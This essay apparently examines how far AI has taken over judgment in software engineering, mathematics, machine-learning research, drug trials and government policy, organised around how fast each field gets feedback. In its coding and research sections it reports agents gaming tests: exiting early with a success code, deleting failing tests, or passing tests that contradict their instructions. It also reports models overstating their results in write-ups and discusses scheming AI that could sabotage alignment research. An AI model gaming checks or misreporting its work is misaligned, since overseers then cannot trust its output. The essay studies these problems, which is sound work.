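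AI now writes most of the code at some leading companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts Claude's share of the company's merged code at over 80% in May 2026, up from the low single digits before Claude Code appeared in February 2025. At Google, AI's share of new code rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% a year later and 75% in April 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*. The share seems to be much lower elsewhere. DX's *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%* bases its figure of about 30% on developers' own estimates at more than 500 organisations in early 2026. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) points out that surveys count different things, so nobody has a reliable figure for the whole industry.

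The share of code written by AI is a weak measure of how much judgment engineers have handed over, even if the figure is reliable, because an engineer who plans a change in detail and reads every line has given up more typing than judgment. Company-wide claims can also mislead. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* examined an earlier claim by Anthropic's chief executive and concluded that the 90% figure held for a minority of teams and that the company average was nearer 50%.

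Who approves the code is a more informative question. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes the process for Claude Code itself, where Claude writes about 90% of the code. Claude runs the tests, and a second agent reviews the change. Several agents then look for bugs while others vote on whether each bug is real, and a separate review covers security. Next, a classifier estimates the risk and decides whether the change needs approval from two people, one or nobody, though some parts of the code always need a person's approval. Anthropic's employees use the new version before its public release.

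From June to September 2026, the number of merged changes to Claude Code more than doubled, and the share that the team later had to undo fell by more than 40%. With exactly double the changes and a drop of exactly 40%, the team would have undone 20% more changes in total, which would still be a good result for twice as many merged changes. The share mainly reflects faults that people notice quickly, so it is a poor measure of how much work the code will take to maintain.

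The software company Intercom also merges some changes without a human reviewer, more than 19% of them according to Rewind's *Review is the bottleneck now*. Intercom undid 0.53% of AI-written changes to its backend, the part users don't see, and 5.39% of human-written ones. That comparison may overstate the AI's reliability, because people may be getting the harder changes. In November 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Ship, whose agents can review, fix and approve customers' code. Kobie (2026), in *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents*, reports Anthropic's warning that the service may miss bugs and security vulnerabilities.

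### When people review what the tests passed

SWE-bench Verified is a widely used set of coding tasks from real open-source projects. A program grades each AI-written change by running tests. In a study METR reported in March 2026, four maintainers of three of these projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes, most of which had passed the tests. The reviewers weren't told whether a person or an AI had written each one.

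Maintainers accepted changes at a rate that was, on average, about 24 percentage points below the automated score. They would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Some broke the project's conventions or were needlessly long, others damaged unrelated code, and some didn't fix the original problem.

Human review is also noisy. When the maintainers reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, they accepted only 68%. METR therefore counted a 68% acceptance rate as a score of 100%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. The 24-point gap remains after this adjustment.

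The agents had only one attempt at each task, whereas a human developer would normally revise the work after a reviewer's comments. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems and doesn't interpret the gap as a limit on what agents can do. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do much better. Some evidence suggested that acceptance was improving about 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores. But when METR counted only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points and was no longer statistically significant.

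Slow review also limits how much firms gain from fast coding. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used records from about 700 firms up to March 2026 to compare those that adopted AI tools at different times. Coding agents raised lines of code by 30% and pull requests by 23%. The number of finished pieces of work didn't rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Reviews took longer, and more of the changes needed revision.

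Using AI to write code also puts pressure on firms to hand over code review. If an agent writes code faster than people can read it, a firm can let the queue grow, hire more reviewers or let AI approve some of the changes. Fast feedback on writing code can therefore lead firms to hand over review too, even though feedback on review decisions is slower.

AI reviewers catch real mistakes. Anthropic went back over the bugs behind past failures of its claude.ai website and found that an automated review of every change would have caught about a third of them. That is impressive, since skilled engineers had missed these bugs, but the review would still have missed about two thirds.

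When the same model writes and reviews code, it may miss the same mistakes twice. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026) makes this objection to Anthropic's process. In the programmer's own records, a different model reviewed 51 changes that Claude had passed and found a serious bug in 29 of them. One person's records are weak evidence, though, and a second review by Claude might have found some of those bugs too.

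### Passing the tests without doing the task

An agent can also pass tests by exploiting them. If the tests for a delivery-cost function check three orders, the agent could write code that returns the expected costs for those three without calculating them. It could also delete a failing test. In 2025 OpenAI described a model that learned during training to exit the program with a success code before all the tests had run.

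In 2025, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues measured how often coding agents put passing tests ahead of following instructions. They gave agents tests that contradicted the instructions, so that an agent could pass only by ignoring what it was asked to do, and leading models often passed.

Weak tests can let bad work through even when an agent isn't trying to exploit them. Suppose each attempt is correct with probability p, correct attempts always pass, and a wrong attempt gets past the tests with probability e. If the agent keeps trying until it passes, the chance that its final answer is correct is

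p / (p + (1 − p)e)

Suppose a coding agent retries each task until its code passes the tests, and that correct code always passes while wrong code passes 10% of the time. If each attempt has a 50% chance of being correct, 91% of the changes that pass will be correct. On a harder task, where that chance is 5%, only 34% will be. The agent eventually passes every time in both cases, so the test results don't show that about two thirds of the hard changes are wrong. These figures assume that attempts are independent, but real agents read the error messages from failed attempts. This makes later attempts more likely to be correct if the agent learns what is wrong with its code, but it makes wrong code more likely to pass if the agent learns only what the tests check.

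Weak tests are common even in benchmarks that experts designed carefully. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. In eight months, the pass rate of leading models on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

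Some tests require details missing from the instructions, so correct work fails. Others check so little that an incomplete fix passes. For 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks, the engineers' most common verdict was that the tests checked too little. A model trained on such tasks would earn full reward for unfinished work.

### Security and maintenance

Most tests check that software does what it should, but security depends on it not doing anything else. A login page may accept the right password and reject a wrong one, as its tests require. It may still let in an attacker who types a database command into the password box, and the owner may not find out for years.

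The evidence on AI's record here is rather old. Blake (2026), in *AI Coding Writes 75% of Google Code but Fails Security*, cites a 2025 report by the security company Veracode, in which AI-written code passed security checks only 55% of the time. That is worrying, but it would be more informative alongside the pass rate for human programmers on the same tasks. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) mentions several studies that found more vulnerabilities in AI-written code than in human-written code.

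AI may also be making security feedback faster. Within weeks, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software, and Anthropic reports that fixing them quickly enough is now the harder job. A scan can now reveal a fault that might have stayed hidden until an attack. But attackers can run similar scans, so the software's owner has less time to fix it.

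Researchers studying maintenance mostly have to rely on proxies. One is the "code smell", a warning sign such as the same rule appearing in two places, as in the shop's invoice page. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* cites a comparison in which AI-written code had 63% more code smells on average. It also cites a study in which teams sped up at first but then accumulated warnings and complexity that slowed them down. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) checked whether problems introduced by 302,600 AI-written changes in 6,299 projects remained in the latest version, and concluded that AI assistants bring hidden maintenance costs. A leftover problem is also only a proxy, since it adds no maintenance work if nobody needs to change that part of the code.

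*AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (2026) describes the long-term effects as largely unexplored. Coding agents came into wide use only in 2025, so nobody can have five years of records on them yet. When those records exist, they will describe models that people stopped using years before, because the feedback loop for long-term effects is longer than the time a model stays in use.

Informal evidence is more encouraging. Many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, though Anthropic notes that they don't all agree. AI may also make maintenance much faster. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought this work would have taken a person four years.

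If AI maintains the code, it matters less whether people can easily follow it, but they would also find it harder to notice when something had gone wrong. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), the Claude Code team already says that nobody keeps a complete picture of its code in mind.

### Other reasons why code came first

Code gives quick, exact feedback, and people handed much of the work of writing it to AI early, as the feedback-loop view predicts. But code is unusual in other ways that could also explain this.

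The programmers who build AI agents started with tools for themselves. Anthropic notes that software engineers were the first to build and use agents at scale. About 30% of the Claude users it surveyed worked in computing occupations, compared with 4% of American workers. This probably explains much of software's lead over other fields. It doesn't explain why programmers handed over execution and kept most of the planning, since they could have built tools for either. People in other occupations also do well with coding agents. In sessions that produced code, 29% of them had a success that Anthropic could verify, for example from passing tests, compared with 34% of people in software jobs.

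Language models also have a lot of public code to learn from. There is plenty of public writing on law and history too, but agents do far less work in those fields. Code archives are unusual in recording which changes people accepted and which they later undid, so the effect of the amount of data is hard to separate from that of the quality of the feedback. Rare programming languages would make a useful test, because their compilers are just as fast but models have much less code to learn from. If agents did nearly as well in those languages, feedback would look more important than data.

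High wages give firms a reason to automate programming, but the same is true of surgery and law. In Anthropic's data on chats about work, tasks typical of the best-paid third of occupations used about twice as much text as those typical of the worst-paid third, but people also took 1.5 times as many turns. Better-paid work therefore involved more use of AI and no less human involvement.

Reversibility is the most convincing rival explanation. Programmers keep every earlier version of their code and can usually restore one in minutes. Anthropic judged only 0.8% of the agent actions in its sample to be irreversible. Wang reports that the Claude Code team worked hard to make mistakes easy to undo as it moved most of the code reading to machines. The team's classifier also assigns human reviewers by risk, so two changes with equally fast tests can get different amounts of human attention. This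 fits the view based on stakes and organisations better than the one based on feedback loop length.

Reversibility and feedback depend on each other, however, because nobody undoes a mistake before noticing it. If a fault costs d per hour, takes a time T to notice and a time U to undo, the loss is about

d × (T + U)

Restoring the old version quickly makes U small, but it does nothing about a security hole that goes unnoticed for two years, and it can't reverse what the software has already done. When Knight Capital's staff put old software back on seven servers, they made the problem worse, and stopping the system didn't undo the trades it had already made.

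Chip design could help to separate the effect of feedback from that of reversibility. Engineers can test a design in a simulator before anyone makes the chip, but a mistake in a finished chip may take months and cost millions to correct. If firms let agents approve chip designs about as early as they let them approve code, that would support the feedback explanation. Reversibility probably matters more if people still sign off every design long after agents have become good at making them.

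## Research, from checked proofs to open-ended questions

Research has feedback loops of almost every length. A mathematician using proof-checking software can learn within minutes whether a proof is valid, while a team testing a drug may wait four years to learn whether it works. Machine learning experiments mostly fall in between. If AI displaces human judgment sooner where feedback is faster, it should take over these kinds of research roughly in order of loop length, starting with proofs and ending with drug trials. These fields are easier to compare than driving and lending because researchers in all of them try to find something new, but drug trials also differ from proofs in that they involve patients and regulators.

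### How a program checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics, such as the claim that the sum of two even numbers is even, in a form that a computer can check.

1. A person or an AI writes the definitions and the claim in Lean. A number is even if it is twice some whole number.
2. The author then writes the proof. If m = 2a and n = 2b, then m + n = 2(a + b), which is twice a whole number.
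3. Lean expands the proof into many small steps, each of which must follow from earlier ones by one of a few fixed rules.
4. A small program called the kernel checks every step. If the author had written 2(a − b) by mistake, the kernel would reject that step and the proof would fail.

The result is a pass or a fail, with no room for opinion. The check is much stricter than a set of coding tests because the proof covers every pair of even numbers. A wrong proof has almost no chance of passing, so nobody needs to trust the AI that wrote it, and an AI that finds a valid proof once in 10,000 attempts can keep guessing until one passes.

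People still have to check the first step. If someone defined "even" wrongly, Lean would accept a proof of a different claim. But the claim and its definitions may fill only a page, even when the proof fills hundreds.

### The mathematics of autumn 2026

OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). On 6 October 2026 the company posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 of the problems, or about 9%. Most of the problems got only a single prompt, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). For those, the model must have made nearly all the choices between reading the question and writing up the answer.

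About 45% of the manuscripts came with computer-checkable proof code, according to the Xena Project, which promotes Lean among mathematicians. That left about 400 for people to read. At two weeks each, one mathematician would need about 15 years to read them.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a single sign error, the sort of mistake the kernel catches. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on.

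Later that month, AI settled a central question in computer science. The problem 3-SAT asks whether some setting of n yes/no variables meets a list of conditions, each of which requires at least one of three variables to have a given value. There are 2ⁿ settings to try. Better methods need far fewer steps, but each extra variable still raised the work by a fixed percentage. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that this was unavoidable. For some constant δ above zero, no method could solve every case in fewer than

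2^(δn)

steps. To refute it, someone had to find a method whose exponent grows more slowly than n. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the exponent grew like √n. Four times as many variables would then double the exponent instead of quadrupling it.

On 26 October, OpenAI released a Lean-checked proof in which its AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) notes that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, and reports that a Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. Many theorems had shown that other problems are hard if the hypothesis is true, and the refutation immediately removed that reason to think them hard. Computer scientists could start building on the result without waiting for referees, who can take a year to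 check a long proof. They mainly had to confirm that the formal statement, including its definition of a step, meant what they thought it meant.

Lean checks whether a proof is correct, not whether the question was worth asking. It accepts a proof that 2 + 2 = 4 just as it accepts one that overturns a famous hypothesis. OpenAI's model didn't need good judgment about which questions to ask, because mathematicians had already identified the problems as open. Feedback on that judgment can take centuries. Pierre de Fermat stated his little theorem in 1640, and its best-known practical use came in 1977, when cryptographers built a new kind of cipher with it.

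A proof checker also doesn't enforce academic norms. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026) reports that mathematicians complained in August 2026 about how OpenAI had presented earlier results. One argued that a company taking part in high-level research should meet the same academic standards as everyone else. OpenAI replied that it takes responsibility for the results being correct and meets the standards expected of human mathematicians.

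### Machine learning with a number to improve

A lot of machine-learning research also has a score, such as how long a model takes to train or how many test questions it gets right. One experiment can take from minutes to weeks. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) lists several such tasks where agents have beaten human experts, including improving small language models and using weaker models to train stronger ones. AI has also become good at reproducing published results. Anthropic describes a benchmark that tests whether a model can do this when given a paper's code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly solved the benchmark fifteen months later.

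People who do this work with AI get faster as the models improve. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot experiment in which participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using one of two Claude models assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with the older Opus 4.6 got in eight.

Inventing a method seems to be harder than tuning one, even when both can be scored equally well. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they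 already knew of the human method, so their results are weak evidence of an ability to invent.

A score shows which ideas work but doesn't supply the ideas. Suppose each idea costs $100 to test. A system with one good idea in a thousand will spend about $100,000 to find it, while a researcher with one in ten will spend about $1,000. Faster experiments help both, but the researcher still has the advantage of choosing better ideas to test.

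### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on how much AI speeds up this research comes from inside Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks reviewing the company's internal data on model performance, computing and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

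The estimate is rough. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and that including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, where feedback is good, so the company could be making slower progress on work that is harder to score.

Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's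 Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what a doubling would imply for researchers. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and didn't see the redacted evidence. Models improve because companies use more computation to train them and because algorithms get better. If computation grows at the rate g_C and algorithms at the rate g_A, and only algorithms speed up, then doubling the total requires algorithmic progress to speed up by a factor of

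2 + g_C / g_A

That is 3 if the two used to contribute equally, and 2.5 if algorithms contributed twice as much. Cotra settles on a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.

She then assumes that researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally, so that

rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × computing for experiments)

Cotra's estimate assumes that, with the same computing power, the pace of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so discovering things two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings her estimate to about ten times. This figure depends heavily on the square-root assumption. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12 times.

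The square root also shows how feedback can hold back research even when AI does the thinking. Ten times as much thinking gives only about three times as many discoveries if experiments don't become faster or more numerous. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), five researchers at leading AI companies considered an extreme case in which each employee becomes 30 digital copies that think 30 times as fast, for 900 times as much thinking in all. They expected computing power for experiments to become the bottleneck. Cotra's formula would still give a 30-fold speed-up, but the gain would be much smaller if thinking were a poor substitute for experiments. METR's Thomas Kwa, giving a personal view, similarly argues that even instant coding can only double a researcher's output if half of their time goes on other work that has to keep pace with the coding.

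Forecasters took the assessment seriously despite the redactions. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded that AI's contribution was five months ahead of their *AI 2027* scenario. They now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down.

### Questions without an answer key

Nobody has a quick score for choosing a research question, deciding what evidence would settle it or knowing when to give up. Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on this kind of work using two unpublished papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model that makes predictions from tables of data is given data unlike what it was built for. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 got the central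 question of each paper, six days, $3,000 of model use and a separate budget for experiments. The original authors then graded what it wrote as they would a conference submission.

The agents surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and fixed crashing machines. They did all the engineering and needed help with only one technical fault, in the software that ran them. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made a prediction about this expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring one 2 and the other 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

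The agents gave up on good ideas too early. Their first hypotheses resembled the authors', but they dropped the most ambitious ones after small, weak tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five hours. Both spent less than half of their budget for model use. One ruled out a whole class of solutions because a few attempts had failed, which its reviewer called a "huge leap".

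The agents also had plenty of quick feedback but used it badly. An AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper rejected every draft over more than a dozen rounds. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of redesigning the experiments. They gave too much weight to a more lenient reviewing tool, which recommended acceptance.

Many of the AI reviewer's objections matched those of the human experts. If a reviewer could reliably recognise good research, its scores might be used for reinforcement learning, which would give this part of research fast feedback too. But Kirgis and colleagues tested the reviewer on only two papers, both bad, so they couldn't tell whether it recognised quality or rejected everything.

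Human review is not a very reliable measure either. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers. They disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the papers the first accepted. The authors in Kirgis and colleagues' study knew their subjects far better than most reviewers do. But they also knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question.

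Two papers are a small sample, and Opus 4.8 is no longer among the best models. A repeat of one test with GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same problems. In a November 2026 test listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, none of six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met Epoch's standard for employees on real tasks from its work. Newer models therefore still seem to fall short on this kind of work, though Epoch's tasks were different.

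These failures are compatible with METR's finding that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* argues that AI can speed up research by shortening researchers' feedback loops, even if nobody knows how to train it to have good taste. An engineer might think of an experiment in the morning, have an agent build and run it, and see the result by lunch. The engineer would then make more slow, unscored decisions each week, while the agent would make nearly all the fast ones.

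Kirgis and colleagues point out that nobody outside the AI companies knows how much of the companies' progress depends on open-ended research and how much on improving well-defined numbers. If it depends mostly on improving those numbers, a company could hand over most of its research to agents that would still fail both of these tests.

### Laboratories and drug trials

Agents can run an experiment on a computer in the time it takes to have lunch, but experiments on cells and patients take longer. In *AI in Science* (2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Nearly half used AI every day, and on average they thought it saved them almost seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that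 as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking.

A small difference in speed is enough to create a backlog. Suppose a laboratory used to generate and test four hypotheses a month. If AI lets it generate eight and test five, it tests 25% more than before, but its backlog grows by 36 hypotheses a year. It then has to decide what to test first, a judgment with slow feedback because nobody learns how the untested ideas would have turned out. The survey relied on scientists' impressions. A growing backlog could also mean that AI produces more ideas that aren't worth testing.

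Drug trials show that extra thinking can do little to shorten some feedback loops. On 9 September 2026, Insilico Medicine gave rentosertib, a drug for scarring of the lungs, to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large trial that usually precedes approval. Insilico found the drug with the help of AI and calls this the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. The lead investigator expects approval in three to four years if all goes well. In that time, an AI that proposed one promising drug a week would propose about 150 to 200.

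AI had a large part in finding rentosertib, a drug candidate for lung scarring, but regulators will decide whether doctors may prescribe it. The feedback view predicts this division of work, because software and laboratory tests can screen molecules fairly quickly, whereas lungs scar over months or years. The view based on stakes and law predicts it too. Regulators would probably keep the decision even if a trial took a week, because a harmful drug can kill people.

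### Two kinds of AI safety research

AI safety research also includes work with fast and slow feedback. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith compares how easily people can evaluate different kinds of work on alignment, the problem of getting AI to behave as its developers intend. Work that aims to improve a number, such as the share of sabotage attempts that a monitoring program catches, is the easiest to evaluate. Ordinary experiments are harder, and conceptual research, which relies on thinking a problem through, is the hardest.

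One example of conceptual research is an argument that an AI trained in a certain way won't resist being switched off, even once it is more capable than people. Such an argument could persuade every reviewer and still be wrong, and the first test might come when the AI was already too capable to correct. AI may not yet be much help in reviewing such arguments, since Kinniment and colleagues found that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Carlsmith also warns that a scheming AI, one that secretly pursues its own goals, could undermine alignment research. This would presumably be easiest where people can't check the work. Methods such as process supervision and debate are meant to make the reasoning itself easier to check.

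If AI takes over measurable research first, it may make AI more capable before it does much to make AI safe. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* tries to estimate this by scoring five areas of safety research and five of capability research on seven factors, each from 1 to 10. Higher scores mean AI should speed up the area more easily. The scores combine the author's judgment with ratings by language models. The table gives the average scores and how much each factor adds to capability research's lead.

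| Factor | Weight | Safety | Capability | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of feedback | 2.5 | 3.43 | 7.50 | +1.18 |
| Limited by labour more than computing | 2.5 | 8.07 | 4.45 | −1.05 |
| Routine engineering more than insight | 1.5 | 4.94 | 7.09 | +0.38 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.52 | 5.57 | +0.01 |
| Companies' incentive to automate | 0.5 | 3.95 | 9.13 | +0.30 |
| Low risk from scheming AI | 0.4 | 1.20 | 8.60 | +0.34 |
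| Available data | 0.2 | 3.25 | 6.80 | +0.08 |
| **Weighted average** | | **5.21** | **6.45** | **+1.24** |

Feedback accounts for nearly the whole gap, because the other six factors roughly cancel out. If safety research had equally good feedback, the gap would shrink from 1.24 to about 0.06. But this model is one person's work over about a week, and its author warns that the result is sensitive to the weights. Alignment theory scores lowest of the ten areas (4.04), but testing for dangerous capabilities (5.93) scores higher than improving the algorithms for a model's initial training (5.37). Some safety research might therefore speed up before some capability research.

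One commenter replied that the feedback loops of capability research will get longer as AI improves. Once models can do most tasks that take a week, the obvious way to measure whether a new model is better is to give it harder ones, and a single result may take weeks to arrive. A quicker proxy might mislead developers. Research on training efficiency is an exception, since developers can keep the model's ability fixed and measure only the cost of training. The commenter thinks that many areas of safety research could still use tasks that take minutes or hours. The commenter also objected that AI may well not be scheming, in which case safety research could keep up. The author answered that removing scheming from the argument wouldn't change the conclusion.

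The order also depends on what people choose to do with AI. The forecast suggests that a company could use each new model only for safety research for its first month, or reserve a share of its computing power for that work. Researchers could also create numerical measures for more safety problems, for example by training small models to deceive and then measuring how well a detector catches them. That would shorten the feedback loop, but the measure would be a proxy. A detector that catches 99% of the lies researchers trained a small model to tell might miss most of the lies a more capable model learned to tell on its own.

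## Policy, where results take years

In the late 1980s California began a programme called GAIN to help people on welfare find work. Riverside County urged people to take any job they could find, while Alameda and Los Angeles counties put more into education and training. A randomised trial compared people in the programme with people left out of it. In the early years Riverside had the largest effects on employment, earnings and welfare payments, and it spent less per person. These results helped persuade many American states to switch from training to "work first".

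*The Long-Term Gains from GAIN* (Hotz, Imbens and Klerman, 2000) extended the comparison to nine years. Riverside's effects tended to shrink while those in Alameda and Los Angeles tended to hold steady or grow, and the advantage of work-first disappeared. By then many states had changed their programmes.

Even nine years of results can't fully settle which approach was better, because the approach varied by county and the trial had only six counties, despite its thousands of participants. If the difference between approaches is as large as the usual variation between counties, a trial needs 16 counties per approach under Lehr's rule. If the difference is half as large, it needs 64 per approach, and California has only 58 counties.

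Nobody saw what training would have done in Riverside, because the control group there showed only what happened without GAIN. Alameda had a different job market and different people on welfare, so it is a poor stand-in. Hotz and colleagues adjusted for the differences between participants, but such adjustments can miss some of them. Once a state puts everyone into the same programme, it has no control group.

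People also disagree about what counts as success. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) puts Riverside's average effect over the nine years at 6.4 percentage points on employment and $249 a quarter on earnings. A legislator who wants to cut welfare spending may be pleased with that, while one who wants to lift families out of poverty may think an extra $1,000 a year is far too little. An AI running the programme would have had the same six counties to learn from, and somebody would still have had to tell it which measure of success to use.

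### What governments have handed over

By late 2026 governments were using AI for much of the paperwork around policy, but there is little public evidence that any of them let it choose a policy.

The most established use of AI in policy is sorting public comments. American agencies must invite comments on proposed rules, and a controversial rule can attract thousands. According to *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee, 2026), the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses AI to judge whether each commenter supports or opposes a rule. The Department of Transportation uses AI agents to categorise comments. The British government announced in 2025 that its in-house tool, Consult, had sorted more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures, with results nearly identical to those of officials. The feedback loop is short because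 officials can sort a few hundred comments themselves and compare the results. However, the AI could score well on average and still miss the one comment that points out a fatal flaw.

Drafting rules is a bigger step. ProPublica reported in January 2026, from records and interviews with six staff members, that the Department of Transportation planned to write safety rules with Google's Gemini. At a demonstration for more than 100 employees, the presenter said Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work. The department's general counsel wanted to get from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days, and told colleagues, "We want good enough." The department had already used AI to draft one aviation rule, which was unpublished at the time. Staff would still check the drafts, and one employee expected the job to become proofreading.

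Tech Policy Press argues that the plan goes well beyond using AI to support officials' decisions. It adds that courts can strike down a rule whose reasoning contains factual or logical errors. Court review gives the department some feedback on how well it explained the rule, perhaps within a year or two, but finding out whether the rule prevents pipeline explosions takes much longer.

Albania seemed to go furthest when it announced an AI "minister", Diella, in September 2025. Diella had started that January as an assistant that helped people find documents on the government's website. Akin reports in *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* that lawyers view the appointment as symbolic because Albania's constitution requires ministers to be mentally competent adult citizens. A decree of 19 September made the prime minister responsible for Diella, according to Kayser-Bril's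 *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*.

The prime minister also wants Diella to take charge of public procurement, to reduce corruption. That would hand over real decisions to Diella, but there is little public evidence that it has awarded a contract on its own. Albania's better-documented uses of AI are closer to office work. Brojka (2026) mentions in *AI in public Procurement* that the government uses AI to translate its laws and align them with those of the European Union. The government also planned to give 83 members of parliament AI assistants by the end of 2026, to write transcripts and brief them on debates they had missed.

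### Robodebt

Governments have gone further in automating decisions about individuals, and they began before modern language models existed. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which started in 2015, aimed to recover overpaid welfare benefits. It worked roughly like this:

1. A program took the income that a person's employers had reported for the year.
2. It divided that income evenly across the year's 26 fortnights.
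3. It compared the average with what the person had told the welfare agency, Centrelink, while on benefits.
4. If the average was higher, it calculated a debt, unless the person supplied other evidence that the agency accepted.

Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, lost the job, and then claimed A$500 a fortnight for the second half, truthfully reporting no income. The program would average the earnings over the year, to A$1,000 a fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, it would calculate an entitlement of only A$50 a fortnight and demand A$5,850 that the person did not owe.

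Centrelink had used averaging before, but only in limited circumstances and often with the recipient's agreement. According to a passage from the official inquiry's report reproduced by Self-Employed Australia, the predicted savings depended on removing the department's staff from most cases. The program was a fixed rule that anyone could apply with a calculator, and it did not adjust to its results. Its fault was so basic that a writer in The Conversation, who had covered averaging in 2017, recalls thinking at the time that Centrelink "couldn't possibly have done that".

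*Accountability and justice* estimates that the Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, or around A$4,000 each. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. The Prime Minister of a later government put the number of victims at more than 500,000 in a statement titled *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

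The scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019, although it was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. It outlasted several inquiries by oversight agencies and numerous tribunal decisions against averaging, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. A Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato, one of the people wrongly charged, finally stopped the scheme by leading the government to admit in 2019 that it was unlawful. In 2020 the government settled a class action and cut all debts based on averaging to zero, as the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recounts.

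Feedback on these decisions could have been fast, because many people could tell that a debt was wrong as soon as the letter arrived. But the government was counting on savings, and a false debt that someone paid without arguing looked the same in the accounts as a real one. As with Knight Capital's 97 emails, there were plenty of warnings but no process for using them to stop the program.

### Forecasts that resolve in months

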